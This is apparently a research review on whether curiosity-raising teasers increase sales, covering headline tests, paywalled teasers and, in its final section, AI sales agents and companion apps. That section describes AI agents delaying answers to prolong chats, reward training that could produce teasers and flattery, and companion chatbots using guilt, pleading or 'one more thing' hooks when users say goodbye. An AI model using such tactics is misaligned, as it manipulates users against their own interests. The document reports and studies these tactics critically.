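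This is a problem for shops, because customers normally see the whole product before they pay. In the car experiment, people who saw the whole car were less keen on it than those who saw half. Sevilla and Meyer did not then show the second group the full car and ask them again, so nobody knows whether their extra liking would have lasted until a sale.

In their last experiment, Sevilla and Meyer spent $300 on Facebook advertisements for an Adidas shoe that would go on sale a month later. The advertisements appeared on 12,804 screens near their university over 48 hours. Three versions hid a little, a moderate amount or a lot of the shoe, and each invited users to click if they liked it. The click rate was 0.55% when a little was hidden, 0.90% when a moderate amount was and 0.51% when a lot was.

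There were only 83 clicks. About 37 were on the moderate version and 24 on the one that hid little, so the comparison that matters most to a shop depends on a difference of 13 clicks. The picture that hid little also lacked the white socks that appeared in the other two. People may also have clicked on the moderate version only to see the rest of the shoe, and the experiment did not measure purchases.

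### Teasing and then telling

A seller can also make customers curious and then answer them before they decide. Ruan, Hsee and Lu (2018) used the name "teasing effect" for their finding that people enjoy information more if someone first makes them curious about it and then supplies it. Mandler, Cziehso and colleagues (2024) summarise this work in *This article is… Consumer reactions to unfinished teasers for digital content*. The 2018 work consisted of seven online experiments with trivia facts and 1,983 participants. Teasing also improved people's attitudes and made them more willing to try something and more likely to choose it, as long as they got the answer.

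Because the participants got the answer, these experiments separate the effect of curiosity from that of missing information better than the experiment with the half-hidden car does. But when Ruan and colleagues let readers choose, the readers preferred to have all the information at once. A customer might enjoy a teasing agent and still say they would have preferred a straight answer. The participants also did not have to pay to satisfy their curiosity, and teasers for articles that people must buy can have the opposite effect.

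A shop can also make people curious about something other than the product. Evan Polman and colleagues put the set-up of a joke on a placard beside the fresh produce in a grocery shop and printed the punchline on the closures of the produce bags, which gave curious shoppers a reason to pick up some vegetables. Sales of fresh produce rose by about 10%, according to figures Polman presented at a 2016 conference. In the American Psychological Association's *Curiosity has the power to change behavior for the better* (2016), Polman argued that such measures cost very little and could increase "participation in desired behaviors for which people often lack motivation". The research later appeared as Polman, Ruttan and Peck (2022), *Using curiosity to incentivize the choice of 'should' options*, where "should" options are things people feel they ought to choose.

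Of these experiments, the one with the joke is closest to what Wu predicted about sales agents, because shoppers paid for what they took. They could also inspect the carrots and read the price, and only the punchline was hidden. This makes curiosity a more plausible cause of the extra sales than in an experiment with a mystery box, although a funny placard may also draw attention to the produce or put people in a good mood. The method may work best for cheap goods, because few people would buy something as expensive as a $300 tent just to learn a punchline.

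### Changed recipes and odd requests

An agent can also appeal to novelty, for instance by mentioning that a product has changed. Kupor, Jia and Tormala tested this in seven experiments in *Change Appeals*. The first used a Facebook advertisement, shown 3,567 times in 24 hours, that invited people to learn about cholesterol guidelines. When the advertisement mentioned that the guidelines had changed, 4.70% of views led to a click, compared with 2.48% when it didn't.

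In another experiment, 402 online participants read about the holiday discounts of Target, an American retailer. All read that Target's current discount strategy was the same as in 2013. Half read that this was a change, and the rest that the strategy had not changed since 2013. Those who read about a change were more curious, and 55% of them asked to read more, compared with 33% of the others. Those who asked then read favourable information, such as $200 off a games console.

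Finally, everybody, including the people who had declined to read more, rated how likely they were to shop in Target's sales and to recommend them. The group that had read about a change averaged 5.01 on a seven-point scale and the other group 4.30, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. Mentioning the change caused this difference, since Kupor and colleagues had assigned the messages at random and counted everyone. With a brand of granola, the effect on the wish to buy was smaller. The share of people who chose to learn about the brand rose from 49% to 71%, but the average intention to eat or recommend it rose only from 4.93 to 5.31.

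Making people curious helped in these experiments because more of them went on to read something favourable. Kupor and colleagues tested this with 1,006 people, some of whom could read good information about Target's discounts and others bad information. Mentioning a change raised the average opinion of the discounts from 6.35 to 6.91 on a nine-point scale when the information was good, and lowered it from 4.10 to 3.59 when it was bad. An agent that answers truthfully would therefore probably sell fewer poor tents if it made customers curious about them.

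Mentioning a change without explaining it can also lower people's opinion of a product. In an experiment with 1,600 people, some had to rate the granola before they could read more. They gave it 6.16 out of nine if its recipe had changed and 6.56 if it hadn't. Kupor and colleagues think this is because people trust things that have stayed the same for a long time. If so, an agent that announces a new design and then moves on to delivery times would have done better not to mention the change.

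Kupor and colleagues argue that novelty doesn't explain their results, since a return to the discounts of 2013 is nothing new. But by Berlyne's definition, a discount strategy that shoppers haven't seen for years can be novel again. The message also opens an information gap, because someone who hears that a recipe has changed doesn't know how. Oddly, people formed a better opinion after reading the favourable information, even though it never explained the change. Perhaps they forgot the question once they had something else to read.

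Unusual requests can have a similar effect. In 1994, Santos, Leve and Pratkanis reported that passers-by were more likely to give money to someone who asked for 17 or 37 cents than to someone who asked for a quarter or any spare change. They named this the pique technique, and Kupor and colleagues cite it as earlier evidence that curiosity helps persuasion. People who usually refuse beggars without thinking may stop to wonder why someone needs exactly 37 cents. But an exact sum also suggests a real need, such as the rest of a bus fare, and people might give for that reason instead. Giving a stranger coins is also not a purchase, and it involves far less money than buying a tent.

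### Curiosity that spills over into other purchases

A customer whose question goes unanswered might spend more on something unrelated. Wiggin, Reimann and Jain (2019), in *Curiosity Tempts Indulgence*, tested this in five experiments. In one, 193 students tried to guess what was in 15 blurred pictures. Half saw the sharp version after each guess, and the other half never did. Each student then watched a film trailer and got a cup of ten chocolates, which they could eat but not take away.

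Among students who watched the trailer for *Schindler's List*, those who had never seen the sharp pictures ate an average of 6.6 chocolates, while those who had seen them ate 4.4. Among students who watched the trailer for *Ocean's Eleven*, a glamorous film about a casino robbery, both groups averaged 4.4. Wiggin and colleagues take this to mean that unsatisfied curiosity creates a general desire for rewards, and that an enjoyable trailer satisfies this desire as well as chocolate does.

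The students' own ratings only weakly support this explanation. Those who never saw the sharp pictures did not report a clearly stronger desire for rewards. They were 0.3 standard deviations more curious, but after the trailer for *Schindler's List* they ate 0.6 standard deviations more chocolates. If curiosity were the only cause, one might expect the effect on eating to be smaller than the effect on curiosity. The students may also have been annoyed that the researchers never showed them the answers, and eaten chocolate to cheer themselves up.

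The other experiments produced a similar pattern with different methods. Wiggin and colleagues asked 302 students to write about something they were still curious about or something they were no longer curious about. The students then imagined planning a three-day trip to the Bahamas, for which they had saved $1,000, and said how much more they would pay to make it luxurious. Those who were still curious said they would pay an extra $543 on average, and the others said $456. When about 200 online workers did the same task, the averages were $573 and $406.

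Curiosity also made people lean towards a luxury gym over an ordinary one when they had a voucher for either. It made no difference in another group of 204 people who were asked only whether they wanted the ordinary gym, so curiosity seems to increase the appeal of luxuries in particular. When 36 students looked at blurred pictures in a brain scanner, those who never saw the answers again ate about two more chocolates than the rest.

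Other researchers have found the same kind of spillover. Wang and Huang (2018) report in *I Want to Know the Answer! Give Me Fish 'n' Chips!* that curiosity makes people choose more indulgent options. They predicted that the effect would persist after a delay but shrink if people got another reward first. *How does incidental curiosity affect consumers' unhealthy eating?* (2019) reports that curious people preferred unhealthier food, including in a simulated grocery-shopping task.

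If the effect carries over to real spending, it helps whoever sells the next treat, which may not be the shop that asked the question. Ivo, still wondering why a designer tried to remove a feature from a tent, might buy a more expensive camping stove from the same shop, or an ice cream on the way to the bus. The effect would also give sellers a reason to leave questions unanswered, whereas teasing improved people's opinions only when they got the answer. But the experiments by Wiggin and colleagues used free chocolates and imaginary holidays, so nobody had to decide whether a luxury was worth their own money.

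### The studies compared

| Curiosity stimulus | Study | Sample | Outcome measured | Result | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clues about a $10 mystery item | Hill and colleagues | 49 students | Stated wish to buy | No clear difference | No |
| Discount revealed after shopping | Hill and colleagues | 105 Americans online | Stated wish to buy | 5.17 against 4.30 out of 7 | No |
| Unknown free gift | Goldsmith and Amir | People imagining a purchase | Response to the offer | As good as for the best gift | No |
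| Car picture, four sixths visible | Sevilla and Meyer | 190 students | Choice of picture over candy bar | 51%, against 42% with one sixth visible | No |
| Half-hidden car | Sevilla and Meyer | 152 online workers | Stated wish to buy | 4.38 against 3.24 out of 9 | No |
| Partly hidden shoe | Sevilla and Meyer | 12,804 Facebook screens | Attention (clicks) | 0.90%, against 0.55% with little hidden | No |
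| Joke beside fresh produce | Polman and colleagues | Grocery shoppers | Payment | About 10% more produce (conference figure) | Yes |
| News that discounts had changed | Kupor and colleagues | 402 online participants | Stated wish to buy | 5.01 against 4.30 out of 7 | No |
| Request for an odd sum | Santos, Leve and Pratkanis | Passers-by | Payment, as a gift | More people gave | Yes |
| Blurred pictures never explained | Wiggin and colleagues | 193 students | Free chocolates eaten | 6.6 against 4.4 after a sad trailer, no difference after a cheerful one | No |
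| Writing about an open question | Wiggin and colleagues | 302 students | Stated spending on a holiday | $543 against $456 extra | No |

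## When curiosity fails to produce a sale or prevents one

In most experiments where curiosity made people more interested in buying, they could satisfy their curiosity for free. A teaser can lose the seller a sale when the answer costs money or when customers notice that someone is trying to make them curious.

### How customers come to see a tactic

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what people know about it. Their model describes how people learn about sellers' goals and tactics and use this knowledge to cope with attempts to persuade them. According to the textbook notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, the model covers beliefs about how a tactic affects the mind, how well it works and whether it is acceptable. Such beliefs can be wrong. For example, when a length limit cuts off a language model's reply, a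 customer may take it for a deliberate cliffhanger.

Persuasion knowledge can only affect a sale if the customer thinks to use it. The same notes cite Campbell and Kirmani (2000), who found that this depends on how easily the seller's motive comes to mind and how much attention the customer can spare. When the outdoor shop's agent tells Ivo that a designer tried to remove a feature from a tent, he may take it for gossip. If he asks which feature, and the agent replies that he will find out after he has paid, the motive is hard to miss. But he could still miss it if he were reading the message while running for his bus.

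In Friestad and Wright's model, customers use attempts to sell to them to refine their opinions of both the product and the seller. Once Ivo sees the remark as a tactic, he may conclude that the agent would have described the feature if it were any good, and he may also stop believing what the agent tells him about waterproofing. Or he may not mind the tactic and keep asking because he wants to know about the tent. In the model, customers respond in whatever way suits their own goals, so a tactic doesn't necessarily fail when they notice it. But a researcher who doesn't know those goals can make the model fit almost any response.

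### Teasers for articles that cost money

Mandler and colleagues tested whether this kind of suspicion lowers sales of online articles and videos. They compared teasers that ended with a complete sentence to teasers that added only the first few words of another. Both held back the rest of the article. The extra words added no information, but they made it more obvious that something was missing.

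In a pilot study, 45 students saw an unfinished teaser for an article about preparing for exams, and 21 of them were then told they would have to pay €0.49 to read on. In their written comments, 47.6% of these 21 mentioned feeling manipulated, compared with none of the 24 who did not have to pay. They also more often mentioned anger (42.9% compared with 16.7%) and disappointment (38.1% compared with 8.3%). Most students in both groups said they were curious. Because all 45 saw an unfinished teaser, the pilot only shows how people react when a publisher asks for money. Those asked to pay might have been just as angry if the teaser had ended with a complete sentence.

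The first experiment measured purchases. Mandler and colleagues gave each of 143 business students two €0.50 vouchers and showed them a teaser for an article about the job market in their field. For 71 of the students, the teaser was left unfinished by adding "In addition, it has been shown that…" at the end. When they clicked to continue, all the students learned that the article cost €0.49. They could spend one voucher on it, or spend both on things like chocolate bars and pencils. Of the 72 students who saw the finished teaser, 24 (33.3%) bought the article, compared with 13 of the 71 (18.3%) who saw the unfinished one.

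The difference is 15 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of

$$0.150 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.333\times 0.667}{72}+\frac{0.183\times 0.817}{71}} = 0.150 \pm 0.141,$$

or about 1 to 29 points. Suppose a publisher sells an article to 333 of every 1,000 people who read a finished teaser. Switching to an unfinished one might then lose it about 10 sales, which it would hardly notice, or about 290, which is nearly all of them. If just one more student had bought the article after the unfinished teaser, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Mandler and colleagues warn readers not to rely on the size of the effect, but they call its direction "indisputable". Their own later results make that too strong.

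The experiment also did not include a group that saw no teaser, so it can't show whether teasing is worse than not teasing. It didn't measure curiosity either. Some students may have been put off by the clumsy ending, or by learning the price only after they started reading. Mandler and colleagues suggest that publishers announce the price early to reduce suspicion, but they did not test this.

In a second experiment, software scored the facial expressions of 56 students from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive) as they read the same teasers. Among students who saw the unfinished teaser, the average score fell from −11.5 in the first five seconds of reading to −25.0 in the five seconds when the price appeared. Among those who saw the finished teaser, the average barely changed, from −15.5 to −13.8. So the unfinished teaser made the request for money more unpleasant. But every student had to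 pay to read on, so the experiment can't show whether the unfinished teaser would have annoyed them without a price.

Three more experiments varied both the ending and whether people had to pay. Participants rated how likely they were to buy the article or video, or to read or watch it if it was free. The table gives their average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Content | Participants | Paid, unfinished teaser | Paid, finished teaser | Free, unfinished teaser | Free, finished teaser |
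|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article about a spring break party | 279 students | 1.13 | 1.40 | 4.27 | 3.30 |
| Video about making money with Bitcoin | 179 students | 1.67 | 2.27 | 4.78 | 4.05 |
| Article with holiday tips | 400 people online | 1.46 | 1.38 | 4.69 | 4.01 |

When the content was free, the unfinished teaser made people keener in all three experiments. When it cost money, the unfinished teaser clearly lowered the wish to buy the party article, but the difference for the Bitcoin video narrowly missed statistical significance. There was no clear difference for the holiday article, although that experiment was the largest and the only one whose plan the researchers had registered in advance. Hardly anyone wanted to pay for any of the three, whether or not the teaser was finished.

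In the experiment with the holiday article, people also rated how curious they were and how obvious it was that the provider was trying to persuade them. When the article cost money, people found the attempt to persuade more obvious after the unfinished teaser (4.54 out of seven) than after the finished one (3.62), but they were about equally curious after both. When the article was free, the unfinished teaser made people more curious (3.88 compared with 3.49), and the attempt to persuade was about equally obvious after both teasers. Mandler and colleagues conclude that having to pay activates persuasion knowledge, which then suppresses the benefits of curiosity.

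Their evidence for this is weak. In their statistical model, the unfinished teaser made the persuasion more obvious, which lowered the wish to buy by only 0.06 points on a seven-point scale. Other influences must have offset this, since the wish to buy did not fall overall. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to notice the persuasion, so people who already disliked the idea of paying may have been more likely to call the teaser an attempt to persuade them.

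The ratings also suggest a simpler explanation. People found the unfinished teaser almost as obviously persuasive when the article was free (4.41) as when it cost money (4.54). So they probably recognised the tactic in both cases, and those who could read for free didn't mind. People who had to pay were also less curious, whichever teaser they saw, perhaps because learning the price made them lose interest in the answer.

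### Headlines that withhold information

There is far more evidence about headlines, because publishers can test them cheaply on large numbers of people. The American website Upworthy became famous for "curiosity gap" headlines, which leave out part of the story to get people to click. One early success was a video whose original title gave only the speaker's name, Zach Wahls, and his subject, family. Upworthy's new headline was "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and the video attracted 17 million views.

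Upworthy routinely showed randomly chosen groups of visitors different headlines and pictures for the same article and counted the clicks. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains the results of 32,487 of these tests, which the company ran between 2013 and 2015. A typical test compared four versions and received 201 clicks in total, according to *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading on a social network* (2024). With only about 50 clicks per version, researchers have to combine many tests to learn much about any style of headline.

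Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, used the archive to investigate why earlier experiments had produced conflicting results. Of nine earlier results, two favoured curiosity headlines, three favoured headlines that summarised the story, and four showed no clear difference. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias suspected that withholding information helps only up to a point, so an experiment's result would depend on how vague its headlines were to begin with.

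Researchers scored each headline from 0 to 5 for how concrete its words were, using ratings that people had given to 40,000 English words and phrases. "Tomato" scores 5 and "idea" scores 1.62. Names of people and places automatically get 5. The analysis covered 8,977 tests in which at least two headlines appeared with the same picture. In the 8.7% of tests where the headlines were vaguest on average, more concrete headlines got more clicks. In the 50.9% where the headlines were most concrete on average, more concrete headlines got fewer clicks. In the remaining tests, concreteness made no clear difference.

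The effects were small. Among the vaguest headlines, the model's predicted click rate is 0.86% for a relatively vague one and 0.91% for a more concrete one, a difference of one click per 2,000 views. Among the most concrete headlines, the predicted rate is 1.17% for a vaguer one and 1.06% for a more concrete one. Concreteness is also only a rough measure of withheld information, since a headline can name a person and a place but not what happened there. Upworthy randomly assigned visitors to headlines, but the headlines differed in more than concreteness, and a vaguer one may also have been funnier.

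Other analyses of the archive suggest that no style of wording reliably wins. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, compared 24,333 pairs of headlines for the same articles. Headlines with words like "she" and "his", which can hide a person's name, won somewhat more often. But all the features they studied, including length and emotional words, together predicted the winner only 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Banerjee and Urminsky (2025), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, found that earlier research and industry advice were sometimes wrong about whether a feature would increase or reduce clicks.

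The archive's maintainers also found in 2024 that 22% of the tests had problems with randomisation, according to the Upworthy Research Archive website. They checked six published studies with the researchers who wrote them and concluded that the problems did not materially affect the findings.

Upworthy's visitors may also have been unusually fond of this kind of headline. In *The curiosity effect*, Scacco and Muddiman report that visitors to nine local newspapers' websites preferred headlines that summarised the story. A customer who wants to know whether a tent fits in a rucksack may be more like those readers than like someone browsing Upworthy for entertainment.

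None of this evidence measures sales. The archive records only views and clicks, and Upworthy's articles were free, so a reader who clicked risked only a little time. Even research on articles for sale may not measure purchases. *Effective Headlines of Newspaper Articles in a Digital Environment* studied headlines that the online kiosk Blendle had rewritten for articles it sold, but measured how many people clicked on them in a newsletter, not how many bought the articles.

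The articles that attract readers can also differ from the ones they will pay for. In *What do news readers want?*, Martin, Pfiffer and Vasserman (2026) estimated demand for different kinds of news from the more or less random moments when an American newspaper required readers to subscribe. Price (2026), who describes research using more than 55 million such moments, reports that the journalism with the biggest audience often isn't what persuades people to subscribe. This concerns articles rather than their headlines, but it shows that a publisher can't safely use clicks to predict subscriptions.

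Readers may also be less willing to share content they opened because of a teaser. Mukherjee, Dutta and De Bruyn (2022), in *Did clickbait crack the code on virality?*, examined 19,386 articles from 27 publishers and found that people on Twitter shared articles with clickbait headlines far less often than other articles. The researchers tried to correct for differences between the articles, but publishers may still choose such headlines for their weaker stories.

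A teaser also takes up space the seller could have used for information. For a study described in UC San Diego's *Missing Information Can Misinform*, Marta Serra-Garcia had freelance writers produce nearly 600 summaries of scientific research. The attention-grabbing summaries contained less information, though they were no more likely to be false. If an agent opens with a riddle about a tent and the customer leaves without asking for the answer, the customer never learns the fact that might have persuaded them to buy it.

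### Dull answers and repeated teasing

Loewenstein observed that satisfying curiosity often disappoints, and a teaser can make this worse by promising too much. In *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, Wasike (2026) cites a headline about the actor Tom Hanks's "tragic" life story. The article was a rambling account of his less successful projects and his family's problems during his childhood. *Trust, Media Credibility, Social Ties, and the Intention to Share* describes clickbait in general as leaving readers feeling let down, though this is not an experimental finding.

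A dull answer can prevent the sale if it comes before payment. In the experiments by Kupor and colleagues, making people curious about a shop's discounts lowered their opinion of the discounts when the information they then read was bad. If Ivo learns that the feature the designer tried to remove is a small pocket for tent pegs, he may be less impressed than if the agent had listed the pocket among the tent's features.

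A seller who reveals the answer only after payment keeps the money unless the customer returns the product, but may lose the customer's next order. The experiments on mystery offers and teasers didn't follow buyers long enough to show whether sellers lose later orders this way.

A very good free sample can also lower sales if the rest of the product is worse. Mandler and colleagues summarise a field experiment by Li, Jain and Kannan (2019) on free samples of 540 book titles. Any sample was better than none for high-quality books, but a high-quality sample could reduce sales of low-quality books, perhaps because readers had already had the best part for free.

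Repeated teasing might become less effective, since customers have more chances to learn what the seller is doing. Upworthy wrote that its curiosity headlines had been incredibly successful only "for a hot minute". But Facebook also changed its algorithm to show people fewer such headlines, so the decline doesn't prove that readers had grown tired of them. Some readers clearly had, since there is a browser extension, Downworthy, that replaces typical clickbait words such as "Awesome" and "WHOA".

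Repetition may also work in the seller's favour. Wasike cites research in which continued exposure to clickbait made such headlines more believable. An AI agent could be especially repetitive, since one instructed to open with a half-told fact will do so every time a regular customer visits. It is unclear how many visits it would take for this to annoy the customer.

Wasike also tested what happens when people learn to recognise the tactic. In an experiment with 858 American social media users, some read a short tutorial on spotting deceitful headlines, and the others read one on how news stories begin. Both groups rated, before and after the tutorial, how likely they were to click on clickbait headlines, read the stories and share them. The average rating fell from 2.99 to 2.85 on a five-point scale among those who had learned about the tactic, and from 2.83 to 2.79 among the others. The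 effect was clear for reading and sharing, but not for clicking.

### When curiosity helps and when it hurts

Five conditions could explain why curiosity increased the wish to buy in some experiments and not in others. Researchers have tested all five in some form, but they mostly measured clicks or stated intentions, so the effect of these conditions on purchases is largely inferred.

The condition with the most direct support is whether people must pay to satisfy their curiosity. Mandler and colleagues randomly assigned people to free or paid content, and unfinished teasers consistently helped only when the content was free. That comparison measured stated intentions, and in their one experiment with purchases, everybody had to pay. The condition also fits the positive results, because Ivo can see his mystery discount without buying anything, and the grocery shoppers who wanted a punchline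 needed only a few vegetables. Articles are also unusual products because the missing information is what's for sale. A tent shop can answer Ivo's question and still have a tent to sell him, so it can probably avoid most of the harm by answering before he pays. This is an inference, because Mandler and colleagues did not study physical products.

Customers probably also need to like what they have seen so far. Sevilla and Meyer's experiment with partly hidden faces supports this, but applying it to buying a product is an inference. But liking the subject is not enough to make people pay. Mandler and colleagues recruited only people interested in the topic for their experiment with the holiday article, and the unfinished teaser still didn't increase participants' wish to buy the article.

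Clicks on headlines and experiments on reading support making the gap neither very small nor very large. In *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity*, people who were told they had answered only a third of the questions about a chapter correctly were more likely to read it than people who weren't told their score. For payment, the closest evidence is a study described in MediaPost's *Paywalls That Pay*, which advises newspapers to give readers a taste of an article before asking them to subscribe. But the study measured clicks on the "subscribe now" button rather than payments, so the best gap size for sales is still an inference. Gap size doesn't explain the results of Mandler and colleagues, whose finished and unfinished teasers withheld the same information.

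How visible the tactic is seems to matter less than one might expect. When Wasike taught people to recognise clickbait, their wish to read and share it fell slightly. Mandler and colleagues measured how obvious the persuasion was but did not vary it separately, so it is only an inference that noticing a tactic stops people from buying. Customers may mind much more if the agent has claimed to give neutral advice.

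Finally, what the buyer is curious about has to be worth knowing. Kupor and colleagues tested this with good and bad information about discounts, but they measured people's opinions, so the effect on sales is inferred.

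## How chatbots raise curiosity and keep users talking

A chatbot can fit a teaser to the person it is talking to and try another if the first one fails, whereas a headline is the same for every reader and can't change when someone ignores it. In experiments where the chatbot had nothing to sell, a single teasing message kept people talking after they had said goodbye.

### What conversation adds to a teaser

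Suppose Ivo asks the outdoor shop's agent whether he can pitch a $300 tent in the rain without soaking the inside. In one version of the conversation, the agent answers at once, "Yes. The inner tent stays clipped to the outer one, so they go up together and the inside stays dry." Ivo asks how much the tent weighs, and the agent tells him 2.4 kilograms. Having sent two messages, he closes the window to think it over.

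In the other version, the agent replies, "Most tents let the rain in while you're putting them up. This one doesn't. Can you guess why?" Ivo guesses that the fabric is thicker. The agent tells him he is wrong and asks when he last got wet pitching a tent. He writes that it was in Wales, while he was threading the poles. "Then you'll like this," the agent replies, "but first, do you camp alone?" Ivo writes that he does and asks the agent to please give him the answer. The agent finally tells him about the inner tent. He asks about the weight and leaves, having sent five messages.

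Ivo learns the same two facts in both versions, but a shop that scored agents by the number of messages would give the agent that delayed the answer a score two and a half times as high.

That agent did several things a printed teaser can't. It asked Ivo to guess, which showed it what he didn't know, and his wrong guess may have made him more curious. After he told his story about Wales, it could present the answer as the solution to his own problem with the poles. It could also choose when to answer, and his last message was a good sign that it had waited long enough. If he had ignored the question about rain, it could have tried one about weight. An agent can try four teasers on the same customer, whereas Upworthy needed a separate group of visitors for each headline it tested.

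Conversation also gives the customer more power than a placard gives its reader, because Ivo can demand a straight answer. If the agent still refuses to give one, its tactic is much easier to notice.

Developers already build chatbots that try to get information from users. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) evaluates such chatbots in customer service. It uses another model to check whether users answered the chatbot's questions or refused, and to rate how smoothly the questions followed from the conversation. A shop could use the answers to recommend a tent that suits the customer better, or to choose a teaser more likely to interest them.

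*Quality Over Clicks* (2026) deals with online shops that suggest questions for customers to click on. Its prompt calls for a model to write three suggestions each time. These should narrow down a broad request, or offer alternatives or something new to explore if the request is already specific. A button reading "Why do some tents have two doors?" could make Ivo curious about something he had never considered. But he could find out with one click, so this technique is much milder than making him wait.

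### How training could produce teasers nobody asked for

A seller can instruct an agent to use teasers, but a model might also learn to use them in training without anyone intending it. Once a model can generate fluent text, developers usually train it further by scoring its replies and making high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from people, from a second model that predicts people's ratings or, in principle, from what users do next.

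Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *EUDAIMONIA* that, as a side effect of this kind of training, models can learn to flatter users and claim a unique understanding of them, because people reliably reward this with good feedback. Teasers could plausibly arise in the same way, though this is only an inference.

Imagine that a developer rewards a model whenever the user writes back. Users write back after 30% of the replies that end with a complete answer and 45% of those that end with a teaser. A common form of training increases the reward while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. In this simplified case, the best result it can reach multiplies the odds of a teaser by

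$$\exp\left(\frac{0.45-0.30}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. If $\beta$ is 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of about 20. A model that used to end 2% of its replies with a teaser would then end 29% of them that way, even if nobody at the company had ever thought about teasers.

The numbers are invented, and they depend on the reward. If people rated the replies instead, some might reward a teaser for offering to explain more, while others might mark it down for leaving the answer incomplete. A model could also have learned to write teasers from clickbait in its initial training text.

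Rewarding long conversations could encourage worse chatbot behavior than teasers. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of people who were often very heavy users. Some had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. It was more than 50% longer after a chatbot misrepresented its sentience. This doesn't prove that such messages prolonged the conversations, since people who are already absorbed may be more likely to prompt them. But training that rewarded length could reinforce these messages even if they didn't cause the longer conversations.

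### Goodbyes in companion apps

Companion apps let people chat with an AI friend or partner. Many earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or paid extras, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user is about to leave.

De Freitas and his colleagues first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing it. In three collections of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and in very long conversations the share could exceed half. De Freitas told Harvard Gazette in *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) that a goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, a tempting moment for a company that earns money from engagement.

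The researchers then tested six popular apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the user for four exchanges before the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the app's reply. None of the 1,200 farewells came from a user who was trying to leave.

In five of the apps, 37.4% of 1,000 replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics. The figure was 43% in an earlier version of the paper. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing, used none of the tactics in 200 replies. Two of the researchers drew up the categories after reading the replies, then classified each reply. They agreed closely with each other, but outsiders might have counted different replies as manipulative.

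In some replies, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon or pressed the user with questions. In others, it pleaded that it would be hurt, ignored the goodbye, or described holding the user back by force. The remaining tactic was the fear-of-missing-out hook, in which the chatbot hints at something the user will miss by leaving. In one example, it mentioned a selfie it had taken and asked if the user wanted to see it. Despite its name, this hook works largely through an information gap, since the user doesn't know what the picture shows. It appeared in 58 of the 1,000 replies.

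De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with more than 3,300 adults in total to test whether the tactics work. In one, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie, then chose one of three farewells to send. Jessie replied with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. They did not know they would get a small bonus for extra time, so the bonus can't have persuaded them to stay.

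In another experiment, 1,137 people only read a short exchange with a fictional companion app. They rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to stop using it and to say bad things about it. The table combines the results of both experiments with the counts from the real apps.

| Reply to the goodbye | Count in 1,000 app replies | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Likely to stop using the app | Likely to speak badly of it |
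|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | n/a | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Fear-of-missing-out hook | 58 | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Holding the user back by force | 50 | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressing for an answer | 74 | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 128 | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
| Pleading that the chatbot needs the user | 79 | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 12 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

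All five tactics made people stay longer. The hook, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," worked best and produced the paper's figure of up to 14 times more engagement. The increase looks so large because hardly anyone answers a neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, people who got the hook sent Jessie about three more messages, of roughly five words each, and stayed 82 seconds longer.

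The comparison also favours the hook, because a neutral goodbye ends the conversation, while anyone who wants to hear "one more thing" has to reply first. A fairer test would include a group that heard the extra remark straight away. The researchers had also told participants to say goodbye, which may have made them easier to delay than people who needed to leave.

### Curiosity, anger and politeness

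De Freitas and colleagues found that people stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger. They read 50 of the conversations that continued after the hook and judged that every one showed curiosity, with replies like "Sure what is it?" Only 4.1% showed annoyance. After the message about holding the user back by force, 13% showed curiosity and 32.6% reacted negatively. Angry people wrote more messages and words, but their anger did not explain the extra time they spent, perhaps because they told the chatbot off and then left.

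Another experiment, with 1,160 people, tested only the hook and a neutral goodbye, after 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The hook worked equally well after both. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100, but people who got it didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than those who got the neutral goodbye. The hook doesn't seem to require a long relationship with the user, so it might work for a shop's agent talking to a first-time visitor.

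However, curiosity may explain less of the effect than the paper suggests. In the statistical model for this experiment, it accounted for 6 or 7 extra seconds and about 0.3 extra messages. That is less than a tenth of the hook's total effect, if that effect was the same as in the earlier experiment. People rated their curiosity only after the conversation ended, which may have made the link look weaker than it was. Some people may have kept talking out of politeness. Across the five tactics, 42.8% of the continued conversations included a courteous reply, and in 75.4% people repeated that they wanted to leave.

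Suspicion may weaken the effect of curiosity. In a 2026 talk with the same title as the paper, De Freitas reported that people were less inclined to keep chatting out of curiosity when they thought the chatbot was trying to manipulate them. This is consistent with the idea that persuasion knowledge protects people.

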